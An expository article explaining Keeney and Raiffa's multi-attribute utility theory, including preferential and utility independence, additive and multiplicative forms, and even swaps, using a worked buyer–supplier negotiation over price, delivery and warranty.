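# Multi-attribute utility and value trade-offs in negotiation: the Keeney–Raiffa framework and its use by software agents

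## Objectives, attributes and the vocabulary of negotiation

Multi-attribute utility theory is a branch of decision analysis. It helps a person who cares about several things state how much of one is worth giving up for another, and turn the answers into a single score. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa gave the theory its standard form in the 1970s. Negotiation analysts use the score to value whole contracts and look for deals that suit both sides better, and software agents use it to make and evaluate offers on someone's behalf.

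A buyer and a supplier negotiating an order might have to agree on three terms and want opposite things on each.

| | Range | Buyer prefers | Supplier prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | £100,000 to £140,000 | lower | higher |
| Delivery time | 2 to 10 weeks | sooner | later |
| Warranty | 1 to 3 years | longer | shorter |

Suppose the talks have reached the middle of every range, with a price of £120,000, delivery in six weeks and a two-year warranty. The supplier now offers to deliver in four weeks for £125,000, with the same warranty. To decide whether the new offer is better, the buyer has to weigh price and delivery time together and judge whether getting the order two weeks sooner is worth £5,000. The supplier has to judge whether the extra £5,000 covers the cost of hurrying the order.

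### Objectives, attributes and scores

An objective is something a party wants to achieve, such as spending less or getting the goods sooner. An attribute is a scale that measures how far the party has achieved it, such as pounds paid or weeks until delivery. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, gives an example from his doctoral work. A nurse at the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts ordered the blood for its blood bank. Two attributes measured how well an ordering policy did. One was the percentage of requested blood that the hospital didn't have in stock. The other was the percentage of blood that passed its legal lifetime, then 21 days, before anyone used it. Ordering more blood tends to improve the first figure and worsen the second.

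The analyst has to draw up the list of attributes. Bell, Keeney and Raiffa (1977), in *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions*, ask that the list be relevant, inclusive, nonoverlapping and operational. Attributes can easily overlap. A buyer who counts both "weeks until delivery" and "weeks of lost production" has probably counted the same concern twice, and will overpay for speed. Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, complain that people typically give too little thought to choosing attributes.

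Some choices need no trade-off. An alternative is dominated if another is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. For the buyer, £125,000 with delivery in six weeks and a two-year warranty is dominated by the same terms at £120,000, and the buyer can reject it without deciding how much a week's earlier delivery is worth. Keeney points out that once the dominated alternatives are gone, doing better on one objective means doing worse on another. Bell and colleagues write that "there is no magic formula for making these value trade-offs", so somebody has to make a judgement.

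The theory offers a way to record such judgements consistently. A value function gives every outcome a number, and the party prefers one certain outcome to another exactly when its number is higher. Only the order of the numbers matters, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 for three contracts carry the same information as scores of 90, 20 and 5. Economists have long called a value function an ordinal utility function, which causes some confusion. A utility function also ranks gambles. Both functions cover all the attributes together, and they can be split into separate parts, one for each attribute, only if certain independence conditions hold. The analyst has to check these conditions with the person concerned.

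The expected utility rule for choosing among gambles is to multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the alternative with the highest total. An alternative that yields outcome *x*ᵢ with probability *p*ᵢ is thus worth Σ *p*ᵢ*u*(*x*ᵢ). Suppose one supplier is equally likely to deliver in two weeks or ten, while another guarantees delivery in six, on otherwise identical terms. If the buyer's utilities for two, six and ten weeks are 1, 0.8 and 0, the gamble is worth 0.5 and the guarantee 0.8, so the buyer should take the guarantee. If the utility of six weeks were 0.3, the buyer should gamble. Both sets of utilities rank the three delivery times in the same order, so a value function alone can't determine the choice. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern justified the rule by deriving it from a short list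 of axioms about consistent choice among gambles.

Keeney divides decision analysis into four steps: structure the problem, put probabilities on what is uncertain, quantify the decision maker's preferences, and evaluate the alternatives. He thought the third step was the weakest when a problem has several objectives. Many models could forecast consequences, but decision makers usually had to combine the output with their preferences informally.

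### Issues, contracts and joint gains

Negotiation adds a second party with its own scores, and it requires some further vocabulary. An issue is an attribute that the parties must settle in the contract. Not every attribute is an issue. For example, the buyer may care how pleasant the supplier's engineers are to deal with, but the contract cannot settle that. Issues are often means to something else. Raiffa, in *Contributions of Applied Systems Analysis to International Negotiation*, advises parties to relate their trade-offs to the underlying interests and, where possible, to discuss those interests openly, because doing so may suggest terms that nobody had proposed.

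A contract here is a package that fixes a level for every issue. Raiffa saw why completeness matters when he helped to negotiate the charter of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a Cold War research centre near Vienna backed by countries from both blocs. The delegates had to settle its location, finances, membership, languages and name. They agreed that nothing was settled until everything was, so a country could give way on one issue and gain on another. No delegate was happy with every clause, but each country accepted the charter because it was better than no agreement.

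A party's BATNA, its best alternative to a negotiated agreement, is what it will do if the talks fail. The buyer's might be a firm quotation from another supplier, and the supplier's might be another customer for the same factory time. The BATNA sets the reservation value, the lowest contract score the party should accept. When price is the only issue, the reservation value corresponds to a single price. With three issues, many different packages can reach it, so a buyer who turns it into a flat rule ("never above £130,000") may refuse a £135,000 contract with very fast delivery that it should have signed. Finding the BATNA can take real work. Raiffa's *Negotiation Analysis Supplement* includes a specimen letter in which a neutral analyst tells two negotiating parties that they will have to think hard about the decision they would face if the talks failed.

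Both parties can improve on the contract in the middle of every range if the buyer would pay up to £8,000 to have the goods two weeks sooner and the supplier would want about £1,700 to make up for the hurry. Moving to four weeks and £125,000 then leaves the buyer £3,000 better off by its own reckoning and the supplier about £3,300 better off by its own. A change of contract that makes at least one party better off and neither worse off is called a joint gain. Splitting the difference on every issue looked fair, but both parties do better under the new contract.

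A dominance check could not have found this gain, because the two parties want opposite things on all three issues. If one contract dominates another for the buyer, the second dominates the first for the supplier. The gain exists because the buyer cares about those two weeks much more than the supplier does. Raiffa makes the general point that joint gains come mainly from differences in how the parties value the possible settlements.

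A contract is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, when no joint gain from it is possible. An efficient contract may still be unacceptable to one party. The contract at £140,000, ten weeks and one year is efficient because any change to it would leave the supplier worse off, but most buyers would reject it.

Raiffa calls bargaining over a single issue distributive. His standard example is an institution selling a house to a developer, where the seller wants a higher price and the buyer wants a lower one. Both may well prefer a sale to no sale, but between any two prices that both would accept, a pound gained by one is a pound lost by the other. He calls a negotiation integrative if it has the potential for joint gains. Adding issues doesn't guarantee that potential. If both parties traded off pounds, weeks and warranty years at the same constant rates, they would still be dividing a fixed total.

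A joint gain does not end the haggling. For delivery in four weeks, any price between £121,700 and £128,000 leaves both sides better off than a settlement in the middle would, but they want opposite ends of that range. Raiffa describes this as a tension between creating value and claiming it. A party that is frank about what it wants helps the other side find a better package, but also reveals how much the other side can demand.

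Much of this bargaining is done by people acting for somebody else, which is one reason to write the trade-offs down. Raiffa considers a negotiator sent by a government. The instructions should rank the possible settlements on each issue and indicate roughly how much each issue matters. A negotiator with a complete and coherent set of trade-offs can look for efficient contracts at the table instead of repeatedly consulting the government. Raiffa adds that such a set is hard for even a single principal to spell out, and far harder for a committee whose members disagree.

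### Where the framework came from

Raiffa came to the subject through game theory. As a graduate student at Michigan in the late 1940s, he worked on submarine detection for the US Navy, read parts of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book on games, and soon began working on the theory himself. In 1957 Harvard offered him a post. Raiffa (2002) recalls in *Decision Analysis* that he and his wife compared Harvard with Columbia, where he was teaching, on ten objectives, and that Harvard won easily. At the Harvard Business School he met the case method of teaching. Case after case involved competing objectives, a lot of uncertainty and rivals to think about, and he felt he had "the wrong set of tools" for them.

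The multi-attribute work began with a summer Raiffa spent at the RAND Corporation, the American policy research institute, in 1964 by his account and 1965 by Keeney's. RAND had asked him to criticise the methods used in its reports, and he found that many of them gave too little attention to competing objectives and neglected what was hard to measure in favour of what was easy. His report, *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives* (1969), described each alternative by its scores on a series of attributes, with examples from transport planning and medical treatment.

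In December 1966 Keeney, then a first-year graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), went to an evening talk by Raiffa and stayed behind to ask about thesis topics. Keeney says in *Remembering Howard Raiffa* (2016) that multiple objectives appealed to him most. Raiffa became his doctoral adviser, although they belonged to different universities, and in June 1969, after finishing his doctorate, Keeney proposed that they write a book together. The book took years, largely because Raiffa was helping to create IIASA and then served as its first director from 1972 to 1975. They finished the manuscript at IIASA and circulated a few copies in 1975 as a working paper, *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*. Wiley published the book in 1976 as *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, and it won the Lanchester Prize for the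 best publication in operations research.

By then Raiffa's interest had moved to negotiation. He had learned a lot about it from five years of talks over IIASA's charter, then three years of managing scientists from rival blocs, but he had no training in it. He went back to Harvard in 1975 to learn. He used his course at the Business School as a laboratory, where students negotiated simulated deals and were graded partly on the results. The course led to *The Art and Science of Negotiation* in 1982 and, two decades later, the much larger *Negotiation Analysis*, which combines decision analysis, game theory and the psychology of choice.

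### Advice for real people

In the preface to *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, Keeney and Raiffa call their approach prescriptive, meant for "normally intelligent people who want to think hard and systematically" about important problems. They distinguish it from descriptive analysis, which studies how people actually choose, and normative analysis, which works out how perfectly rational beings would choose. The nurse at the Cambridge Hospital is an example of the people they had in mind. She had a liberal arts degree and no formal scientific training, yet Keeney obtained from her a utility function that seemed to represent her preferences reasonably well.

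A descriptive model should fit the evidence, a normative model should be an acceptable ideal of rational choice, and a prescriptive model, as Raiffa puts it, should help people make better decisions.

The distinction matters more in negotiation than in individual choice because game theory already offered a normative account of negotiation. Game theory is the study of what each player should do when all of them are fully rational and know that the others are. Players may hold private information, but they must then agree on the probability distribution from which it was drawn. The buyer in the example doesn't know what hurrying costs the supplier, and the two share no probability distribution over that cost. The buyer may not be sure what its own two weeks are worth. Raiffa, who had co-written a standard text on game theory, concluded that it clarifies thinking but seldom yields usable advice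 for a party in that position.

In Raiffa's deliberately asymmetric alternative, the analyst advises one party using that party's own trade-offs, and predicts the other side's behaviour from evidence about how people actually negotiate. Some would call it presumptuous to give advice before anyone properly understands how negotiations work, but Raiffa replied that advice can't wait for that understanding because it is never complete.

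A harder objection is that real people often break the axioms of expected utility, and *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* asks what the point of decision analysis is if they do. On the prescriptive view, these violations are part of the reason for offering help, since someone whose unaided choices were already consistent would have little use for an analyst. That reply works only if people would want to remove an inconsistency once they saw it in their own answers. It also leaves the test of "better decisions" rather loose, because the buyer's choice is judged against the buyer's own considered preferences, which the method helps to shape. Joint gains give a firmer test, at least where each party's scores are known, because if both parties could have done better under another contract, they missed a joint gain whether or not one accepts the axioms.

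## Trading off attributes when outcomes are certain

When outcomes are certain, a person with conflicting objectives repeatedly faces a question that Keeney and Raiffa (1993) pose in *Tradeoffs Under Certainty*: how much achievement on one objective would the person give up to improve another by a fixed amount? The buyer has already answered one such question by saying it would pay up to £8,000 to have the goods two weeks sooner. A few such answers can determine a score for every possible contract, but only if the buyer's preferences have a particular structure.

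### Indifference curves and trade-off rates

If the warranty is fixed at two years, contracts can be plotted on a graph with price on one axis and delivery time on the other. The buyer says that £120,000 with delivery in six weeks is exactly as good as £124,000 with delivery in five, £128,000 with four, or £116,000 with seven. A line through these points is an indifference curve, or iso-value curve, which is the set of contracts that the buyer scores equally. Contracts that the buyer scores higher or lower lie on other curves.

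The slope of the curve gives the trade-off rate, the amount of one attribute that a party would give up for one more unit of another. The buyer's rate is £4,000 a week at every point because value is linear on each issue in this example. Real curves usually bend, so a trade-off rate applies only at a stated contract. A buyer with seven weeks of stock might pay £10,000 to bring delivery forward from week eight to week seven, and almost nothing to bring it from week three to week two.

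### Preferential independence

That graph assumed a two-year warranty. If the buyer needed a new graph for every warranty length, the method would be tedious with three issues and unworkable with ten.

Price and delivery are preferentially independent of warranty if the buyer's trade-offs between them are the same whatever the warranty. For example, if the buyer prefers paying £124,000 for delivery in four weeks to paying £120,000 for delivery in six weeks when both offers have a one-year warranty, it must have the same preference when both have a three-year warranty. Attributes are mutually preferentially independent when every group of them is preferentially independent of the rest.

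The condition can fail in ordinary business. Suppose that with a one-year warranty the buyer would test every part before installing it. Testing takes time, so the buyer would pay £6,000 for each week of earlier delivery. With a three-year warranty it would skip the tests and pay only £4,000 per week. In both cases it still wants a lower price and sooner delivery, so checking one issue at a time would not reveal the failure, which appears only in the trade-off between price and delivery time.

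Bouyssou and Pirlot give a cruder example in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, their survey of the mathematics of multi-criteria decisions. A diner who wants red wine with beef and white with fish cannot rank the wines without knowing the meal. They add that many authors blame such failures on badly chosen attributes. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, describes a house buyer who would like a park or a swimming pool nearby, but cares much less about either once she has the other. Replacing both attributes with "facilities for exercise" removes this dependence. The buyer of parts could similarly count the weeks until the parts are in use instead of the weeks until they arrive.

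### The additive value function

If independence holds, the score can take a simple form:

*V*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the contract's level on issue *i*, and *v*ᵢ converts that level into a number from 0 (the worst in the range) to 1 (the best). The weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) states the theorem that, with three or more attributes, an additive value function exists if and only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent.

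The theorem also needs some technical conditions. The person must be able to compare any two contracts, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C. At least three attributes must affect their preferences. If one level of an attribute makes a contract better than some rival and another level makes it worse, a level in between must make the two equally good. No improvement can be so large that repeated smaller ones never add up to it.

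An additive score requires independence because two contracts with the same warranty have the same warranty term in their totals. The terms cancel, so the warranty can't affect the comparison. The converse is more surprising, because it lets us derive numbers that can be added from preferences that only rank the options. Bouyssou and Pirlot explain it by analogy with length. To measure a rod, you lay copies of a standard rod end to end and count them. With preferences, a fixed step on one attribute can serve as the standard rod for measuring another.

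The buyer's worst contract is £140,000, delivery in ten weeks and a one-year warranty. A price cut of £4,000 from there is the standard step. The buyer judges that delivery in nine weeks would be exactly as good as the cut, so going from ten weeks to nine is also one step. It then judges £140,000 with eight weeks to be as good as £136,000 with nine, so eight weeks is two steps. Steps on price are found the same way, using the week from ten to nine as the standard. The buyer judges £132,000 with ten weeks to be as good as £136,000 with nine, so £132,000 is two steps. An extra year of warranty is also worth one step.

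Adding up steps gives a valid score only if contracts with the same total are equally good. Nothing so far guarantees that £132,000 with nine weeks is as good as £136,000 with eight, both with a one-year warranty, although each is three steps up from the worst contract. The third attribute supplies the proof:

1. Start from £132,000, nine weeks and one year. Exchange a week of delivery for a year of warranty, which gives £132,000, ten weeks and two years.
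2. Exchange two price steps for two delivery steps, which gives £140,000, eight weeks and two years.
3. Exchange the year of warranty for a price step, which gives £136,000, eight weeks and one year.

The buyer has already judged each of these exchanges to be even when the remaining issue was at a different level. Preferential independence means that they are also even at this level. The same reasoning applies to the rest of the grid, and smaller steps extend it to the points in between.

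The result provides much more than a ranking. Squaring every total would leave the order of the contracts unchanged, but the squares would no longer be sums of one number per issue. Bouyssou and Pirlot show that we can choose only a zero point for each issue and one unit for all of them.

### Why two attributes need more

When price and delivery time are the only attributes, there is no third attribute, such as warranty, to link trade-offs between them. Preferential independence then means only that the buyer prefers a lower price at every delivery time and sooner delivery at every price. This doesn't restrict how the trade-off rate between price and delivery time varies, so the theorem needs an extra condition, known as corresponding trade-offs.

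Suppose that at a price of £120,000, a buyer with curved preferences would pay £4,000 more to cut delivery from six weeks to five, and the same amount to cut it from ten weeks to eight. At £130,000, it would pay only £3,000 more to cut delivery from six weeks to five. The condition requires that at that price it would also pay exactly £3,000 to cut delivery from ten weeks to eight. If it would pay any other amount, no additive function fits its preferences. Morton's example of a failure is a house buyer who would use extra floor space for parties if the house were cheap, but would have no money left for parties if it were expensive, so the space would only mean more cleaning.

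The economist Gérard Debreu reached the two-attribute result through geometry in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 1983; first published in 1960). The graph has three families of curves: lines of equal price, lines of equal delivery time, and the buyer's indifference curves. Debreu used a theorem by Thomsen and Blaschke about when such a graph can be stretched so that each family becomes a set of parallel straight lines. If it can, the new axes are the two value functions, and the score is their sum.

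The psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey arrived at the theory independently in 1964, using algebra, and it became known as conjoint measurement. It overturned a British scientific committee's 1940 conclusion that psychological attributes could not be measured because nobody could join them end to end like rods.

### Building the function step by step

Stepping along a grid takes many delicate judgements, and an error in an early one spreads to the rest. A shorter method is to find mid-value points. The mid-value of a range is the level that splits it into two improvements for which the person would give up the same amount of some other attribute. For delivery times between ten weeks and two, the buyer's mid-value is six weeks, because it would pay £16,000 for either half of the improvement. Six weeks therefore scores 0.5. Finding the mid-value of each half gives scores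 of 0.25 for eight weeks and 0.75 for four, and the analyst can draw a line through the points.

The line need not be straight. Morton's house buyer has a price range of £120,000 to £220,000 and a mid-value of £180,000, so the first £40,000 off the top price is worth as much to her as the next £60,000.

The mid-value of an attribute's range is the level at which a person would give up the same amount of another attribute for the improvement below it as for the improvement above it. Smith and Dyer show that asking only "which level gives half the improvement?" can produce a different answer. They imagine someone who values a life by multiplying its quality, from 0.2 to 1, by the square root of the years lived, up to 50. (A further factor for consumption stays constant.) Asked for half the improvement in quality, this person would probably say 0.6. The correct mid-value is about 0.45, because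 the person would give up 40 of the 50 years to get from 0.2 to 0.45, and also 40 of the 50 to get from 0.45 to 1. An additive function exists for these preferences, since logarithms turn the product into a sum, but the answer of 0.6 leads to a different function that can rank lives in the wrong order.

Smith and Dyer know of only one application of the full mid-value technique, and they aren't sure that even its subjects thought about the other attribute. Most analysts ask the short question. This is safe if an improvement on one attribute seems equally large whatever the levels of the others, which Smith and Dyer call difference independence. Some theorists dislike the question itself because it doesn't correspond to any choice. The economist Mark Machina wrote that, if asked to compare the strength of two preferences, he would reply "by asking what it meant".

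Putting a price on each improvement avoids that difficulty, because paying is a choice. The usual shortcut assumes that the amount a person would pay for an improvement doesn't depend on how much they are already paying. This is true for the buyer, whose value is linear in price.

The weights come from further indifference judgements. Start again at the buyer's worst contract:

- The buyer is indifferent between cutting delivery from ten weeks to two and cutting the price to £108,000. That price is 80% of the way from £140,000 to £100,000, so delivery's weight is 0.8 times the weight on price.
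- It is indifferent between extending the warranty from one year to three and cutting the price to £132,000. That is 20% of the way, so the weight on warranty is 0.2 times the weight on price.

Since the weights add up to 1, they must be 0.5 for price, 0.4 for delivery and 0.1 for warranty.

When an issue has only a few possible settlements, an exact match may not exist. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a method in which the analyst asks only which of two contracts the person prefers. The analyst writes each answer as an inequality between unknown scores, then uses linear programming to search for scores that satisfy all the inequalities. If there are none, the person can reconsider some answers or the analyst can accept the closest fit.

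### What a week and a year are worth

One can also work backwards from the weights to the trade-off rates. For the buyer, the £40,000 price range has a weight of 0.5, so £1,000 is worth 0.0125. The eight-week delivery range has a weight of 0.4, so one week is worth 0.05, or £4,000. The two-year warranty range has a weight of 0.1, so one year is also worth £4,000. The supplier's weights are 0.6 for price, 0.1 for delivery and 0.3 for warranty, and the same arithmetic gives quite different rates.

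| | Worth to the buyer | Cost to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery one week sooner | £4,000 | about £833 |
| One more year of warranty | £4,000 | £10,000 |

Any price between the two figures in the same row leaves both parties better off, so the supplier's offer of two weeks for £5,000 suited them both. A year of warranty, however, costs the supplier more than it is worth to the buyer, so the parties should shorten the warranty and lower the price. Cutting the warranty by one year and the price by £7,000 would leave each of them £3,000 better off.

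### Weights mean nothing without ranges

A weight is the share of the total score that a party gains when an issue moves from its worst level to its best *in the stated range*. Suppose the parties learn that the price will certainly fall between £110,000 and £130,000. The possible gain on price is now half what it was, or 0.25 on the old scale, while the possible gains on delivery and warranty are still 0.4 and 0.1. Dividing each gain by the new total of 0.75 gives the new weights.

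| Price range | Price weight | Delivery weight | Warranty weight | Value of a week | Value of a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100,000 to £140,000 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | £4,000 | £4,000 |
| £110,000 to £130,000 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.13 | £4,000 | £4,000 |

Delivery now has a larger weight than price, yet the buyer would make exactly the same choices as before.

If the buyer narrowed the price range but kept the old weights, an extra £1,000 on the price would count for 0.025 instead of 0.0125. This would halve the apparent value of a week to £2,000, and the buyer would wrongly reject the offer of two weeks for £5,000.

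This is why analysts object to asking people how "important" an issue is. People tend to answer without thinking about ranges. Bouyssou and Pirlot say that asking whether one attribute is more important than another makes no sense. Morton likens weights to exchange rates between currencies, which can't be set by asking whether pounds are more important than euros.

### Even swaps

Someone choosing once among a few alternatives may not need a formula. *Even Swaps*, first published in 1998 (Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa, 2020), describes a method that cancels attributes one at a time. If every alternative has the same level on an attribute, the chooser can cross it out. Where the levels differ, the chooser makes them equal and adjusts another attribute to compensate, so that the altered alternative is exactly as good as the original.

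Bouyssou and Pirlot illustrate the method with the example of a consultant choosing among five offices. The consultant eliminates one office because another dominates it. A second office's only advantage over office D is that it is $50 a month cheaper, and the consultant eliminates it too, leaving three.

| | Office B | Office C | Office D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commute | 25 minutes | 20 minutes | 25 minutes |
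| Clients nearby | 80% | 70% | 85% |
| Services | phone and fax | none | full |
| Size (square feet) | 700 | 500 | 950 |
| Monthly rent | $1,700 | $1,500 | $1,900 |

The consultant supposes that C's commute is also 25 minutes, and judges that having 78% of clients nearby would make up for the lost time. All the commutes are now equal, so the consultant can ignore them. Adding phone and fax at C would be worth $250 a month, so its rent becomes $1,750. Reducing D's services to phone and fax would be offset by taking $100 off its rent, which becomes $1,800. Services are now equal too, and B beats C on every remaining attribute, so the consultant eliminates C. The consultant would pay $250 a month for another 250 square feet at B, which raises its rent to $1,950. D is then the same size as B, cheaper and closer to more clients, so the consultant chooses D.

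The consultant chose an office using four swaps and no weights. The trade-offs did not have to be preferentially independent, because each judgement concerned a particular office with particular features. The judgements are no easier, though, and Hammond and colleagues accept in *Even swaps* that people still have to make hard choices about values.

The method also produces nothing reusable, so if a sixth office came on the market, the consultant would have to start swapping again. This is a serious drawback for a negotiator, who has to judge a series of offers and come up with new ones. *A Preference Programming Approach to Make the Even Swaps Method Even Easier* proposes a compromise in which the person makes swaps as usual, while a model built from the answers identifies alternatives that are practically dominated and suggests which attribute to swap next.

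### Values that seem impossible to compare

All of these methods assume that the trade-off question has an answer, but critics object that some values can't be compared. When Bell and colleagues call attributes incommensurable, they mean that the units differ, as dollars differ from lives or levels of pollution. Different units alone don't prevent comparison, since the buyer easily trades pounds for weeks.

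The deeper, philosophical objection is that some preferences can't be scored at all. Suppose the contract must also settle safety standards at the supplier's factory, and the buyer can't say whether a cheap contract is better or worse than a safe one. If the two were equally good, taking another £100 off the cheap contract should make it the better one, but the buyer finds the choice just as hard as before. So neither contract is better, and they aren't equal either. No score can represent that, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The theorem avoids the problem only by assuming that the person can compare any two contracts.

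The usual reply is that the choice has to be made anyway. Bell and colleagues point out that many such trade-offs are settled by markets in capitalist countries and by planning agencies in socialist ones. A buyer that turns down a safety clause costing £50,000 acts as though the clause were worth less than £50,000. Morton adds that the question is often badly put. "Which is more important, saving money or saving lives?" has no answer, but people can say how much they would pay for a safety feature that saves a given number of lives on average.

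This reply shows that people must choose, but not that they already have a trade-off rate. The figure for safety may be better understood as a policy that the buyer adopts. It is still useful because it keeps the buyer from paying £50,000 for a protection in one clause and refusing a better one for £10,000 in the next.

The theory doesn't require that enough money can make up for anything. In Bouyssou and Pirlot's example of a firm that could invest in software or in cocaine, the technical conditions don't require that some level of profit would make the cocaine project acceptable. They do rule out strict priority, where the smallest gain in safety outweighs any sum of money. A buyer that gives safety this priority can make a safety standard a condition of signing and consider trade-offs only among contracts that meet it.

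A rough estimate is often enough. If the buyer can say only that a week is worth between £3,000 and £6,000, it should still accept two weeks for £5,000. It needs a more precise estimate only if the supplier asks between £6,000 and £12,000 for the two weeks.

Breaking a contract into attributes can also leave out relevant information. Fishburn (1977), in *A Survey of Multiattribute/Multicriterion Evaluation Theories*, warns against taking lightly the assumption that two alternatives with the same attribute levels are equally good. Two suppliers offering the same price, delivery time and warranty get the same score, even if the buyer has good reason to distrust one of them. The buyer can add reliability as an attribute, but only if it notices the omission.

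## Utility functions when outcomes are uncertain

A buyer that distrusts a supplier can't be sure what it will get from a contract, because the supplier may promise delivery in six weeks and take ten. The additive value function *V* ranks contracts correctly when their outcomes are certain, but the buyer can't use it to decide whether to take that risk.

### Why a value function can't rank gambles

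Only the order of a value function's numbers matters, so their averages may not rank gambles reliably. Suppose the buyer can choose between a contract that scores 0.45 and a gamble with an even chance of a contract scoring 0.9 or one scoring 0.1. The gamble looks better because its average score is 0.5. If we replace every score by its square root, which preserves the order, the gamble averages 0.63 and the certain contract scores 0.67, so the certain contract looks better. The buyer's preferences among contracts without risk are consistent with both sets of scores, so we cannot use them to decide which average to trust.

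The analyst chose the original scores to make trade-offs add up, and never asked the buyer about probabilities. So the original scores aren't necessarily the right ones to average just because they are sums of one number per issue and their square roots are not.

Averaging the attributes themselves can also fail to reflect people's preferences. Keeney (1976), in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, compares a policy that kills half the fish in a stream with one that has an equal chance of killing all of them or none. Both policies have the same expected loss, but Keeney thinks most people would prefer the certain loss of half.

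A utility function has to come from questions about gambles. The analyst gives the worst contract a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, which sets the scale's zero point and unit, its only arbitrary features. The utility of any contract in between is the probability *p* at which the buyer is indifferent between having that contract for certain and taking a gamble with a chance *p* of the best and 1 − *p* of the worst.

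Peter Fishburn, in a chapter for Bell and colleagues, warns that people seldom have one exact probability in mind and that their answers may depend on which two contracts serve as the fixed points. The number of questions is also a problem. With five levels per issue, three issues make 125 contracts and ten issues make almost ten million. Independence conditions reduce the task to one function per issue and a few constants.

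### Utility independence and additive independence

An attribute is utility independent of the others if preferences among gambles on it do not depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. For example, a buyer offered an even chance of delivery in two weeks or ten, at £120,000 with a two-year warranty, might be equally happy with certain delivery in six and a half weeks, which is the gamble's certainty equivalent. If delivery is utility independent of price and warranty, the certainty equivalent will be the same at £100,000 or £140,000, and with any length of warranty. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, suggest asking for the certainty equivalent at three equally spaced levels of the other attribute and tolerating small differences.

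The buyer in this example accepts an outcome half a week worse than the six-week average to avoid the risk. That half week is the risk premium. Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, first asked when the risk premium for one attribute would stay the same as the other attributes changed, then generalised the condition to attributes with no natural numerical scale.

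The condition can easily fail. A buyer that has paid only £100,000 may have cash left to rent substitute parts if the delivery is late, so it might accept a gamble on delivery time that it would refuse at £140,000. The condition can also hold in only one direction. For example, a buyer may be equally willing to gamble on delivery time at every price, but less willing to gamble on price when delivery is slow.

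Additive independence is a stronger condition. It requires that preferences among gambles depend only on the probabilities of each attribute's levels, not on how levels of different attributes are paired. Fishburn's example is income over two years. One gamble gives an even chance of $10,000 in both years or $20,000 in both. Another gives an even chance of $10,000 then $20,000, or $20,000 then $10,000. Under both gambles, each year has an even chance of each income, so additive independence requires indifference. Yet some people would prefer the gamble that guarantees one good year. Fishburn's chapter also reports an experiment by Delbeke and Fauville with pairs of attributes such as careers and salaries, in which most subjects violated the condition.

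For any given group of attributes, additive independence implies utility independence, which implies preferential independence, but neither converse holds. Under additive independence, the way attribute levels are paired does not affect preferences, so fixed levels of the other attributes contribute equally to both gambles and cancel out. A certain outcome is a gamble with a probability of 1, so if preferences among gambles do not depend on the fixed levels of the other attributes, neither do preferences among certain outcomes.

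### Keeney's theorem

Most people fail the test for additive independence in at least some settings, so it would be a poor foundation for a general method. Keeney states a theorem in his 1975 survey that asks for much less. It applies to three or more attributes. Pick one of them, say delivery, and check two things:

- Delivery and each other attribute, taken as a pair, are preferentially independent of the rest.
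- Delivery alone is utility independent of all the others.

If both hold, the utility function is either additive,

*u*(*x*) = Σ *k*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ)

or multiplicative,

1 + *k* *u*(*x*) = Π [1 + *k* *k*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ)]

Each *u*ᵢ is a utility function for one issue, running from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. The constant *k*ᵢ is the utility of a contract with issue *i* at its best level and every other issue at its worst. The remaining constant, *k*, is greater than −1 and not zero. When every issue is at its best level, *u* and all the *u*ᵢ equal 1, which leaves

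1 + *k* = Π (1 + *k* *k*ᵢ)

This equation determines *k* once the *k*ᵢ are known.

The buyer has to check three assumptions. Its trade-offs between delivery and price must not depend on the warranty, its trade-offs between delivery and warranty must not depend on the price, and its attitude to gambles on delivery must not depend on the price or the warranty. *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, the 1974 paper behind the theorem, points out that the number of assumptions always equals the number of attributes. Each assumption concerns either a trade-off between two attributes or a gamble on one, so a decision maker can reasonably judge whether it holds. The paper sketches a six-attribute application to the development of Mexico City's airport.

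No separate condition on gambles over two issues at once is needed, because the trade-off conditions take its place. Fishburn explains that if the buyer's attitude to gambles on delivery and its trade-offs between delivery and price are both stable, then under mild technical conditions its attitude to gambles on delivery and price together must also be stable.

With only two attributes, no such trade-off conditions apply, and each attribute must be utility independent of the other. Keeney checked this condition with the nurse at the Cambridge Hospital before writing down her utility function for shortages and outdated blood.

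The two-attribute case also shows where the product comes from. As in Keeney, the attributes are *x* and *y*, their worst levels are *x*₀ and *y*₀, and *u*(*x*₀, *y*₀) = 0.

1. Gambles on *x* rank the same way at every level of *y*. The utility function for *x* at one level of *y* must therefore be a stretched and shifted copy of the function at *y*₀, so *u*(*x*, *y*) = *u*(*x*₀, *y*) + *a*(*y*)*u*(*x*, *y*₀).
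2. By the same argument for gambles on *y*, *u*(*x*, *y*) = *u*(*x*, *y*₀) + *b*(*x*)*u*(*x*₀, *y*).
3. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives [*a*(*y*) − 1]/*u*(*x*₀, *y*) = [*b*(*x*) − 1]/*u*(*x*, *y*₀).
4. The left side depends only on *y* and the right side only on *x*, so both must equal a constant, *k*.
5. Hence *a*(*y*) = 1 + *k* *u*(*x*₀, *y*), and substituting this into step 1 gives *u*(*x*, *y*) = *u*(*x*, *y*₀) + *u*(*x*₀, *y*) + *k* *u*(*x*, *y*₀)*u*(*x*₀, *y*).

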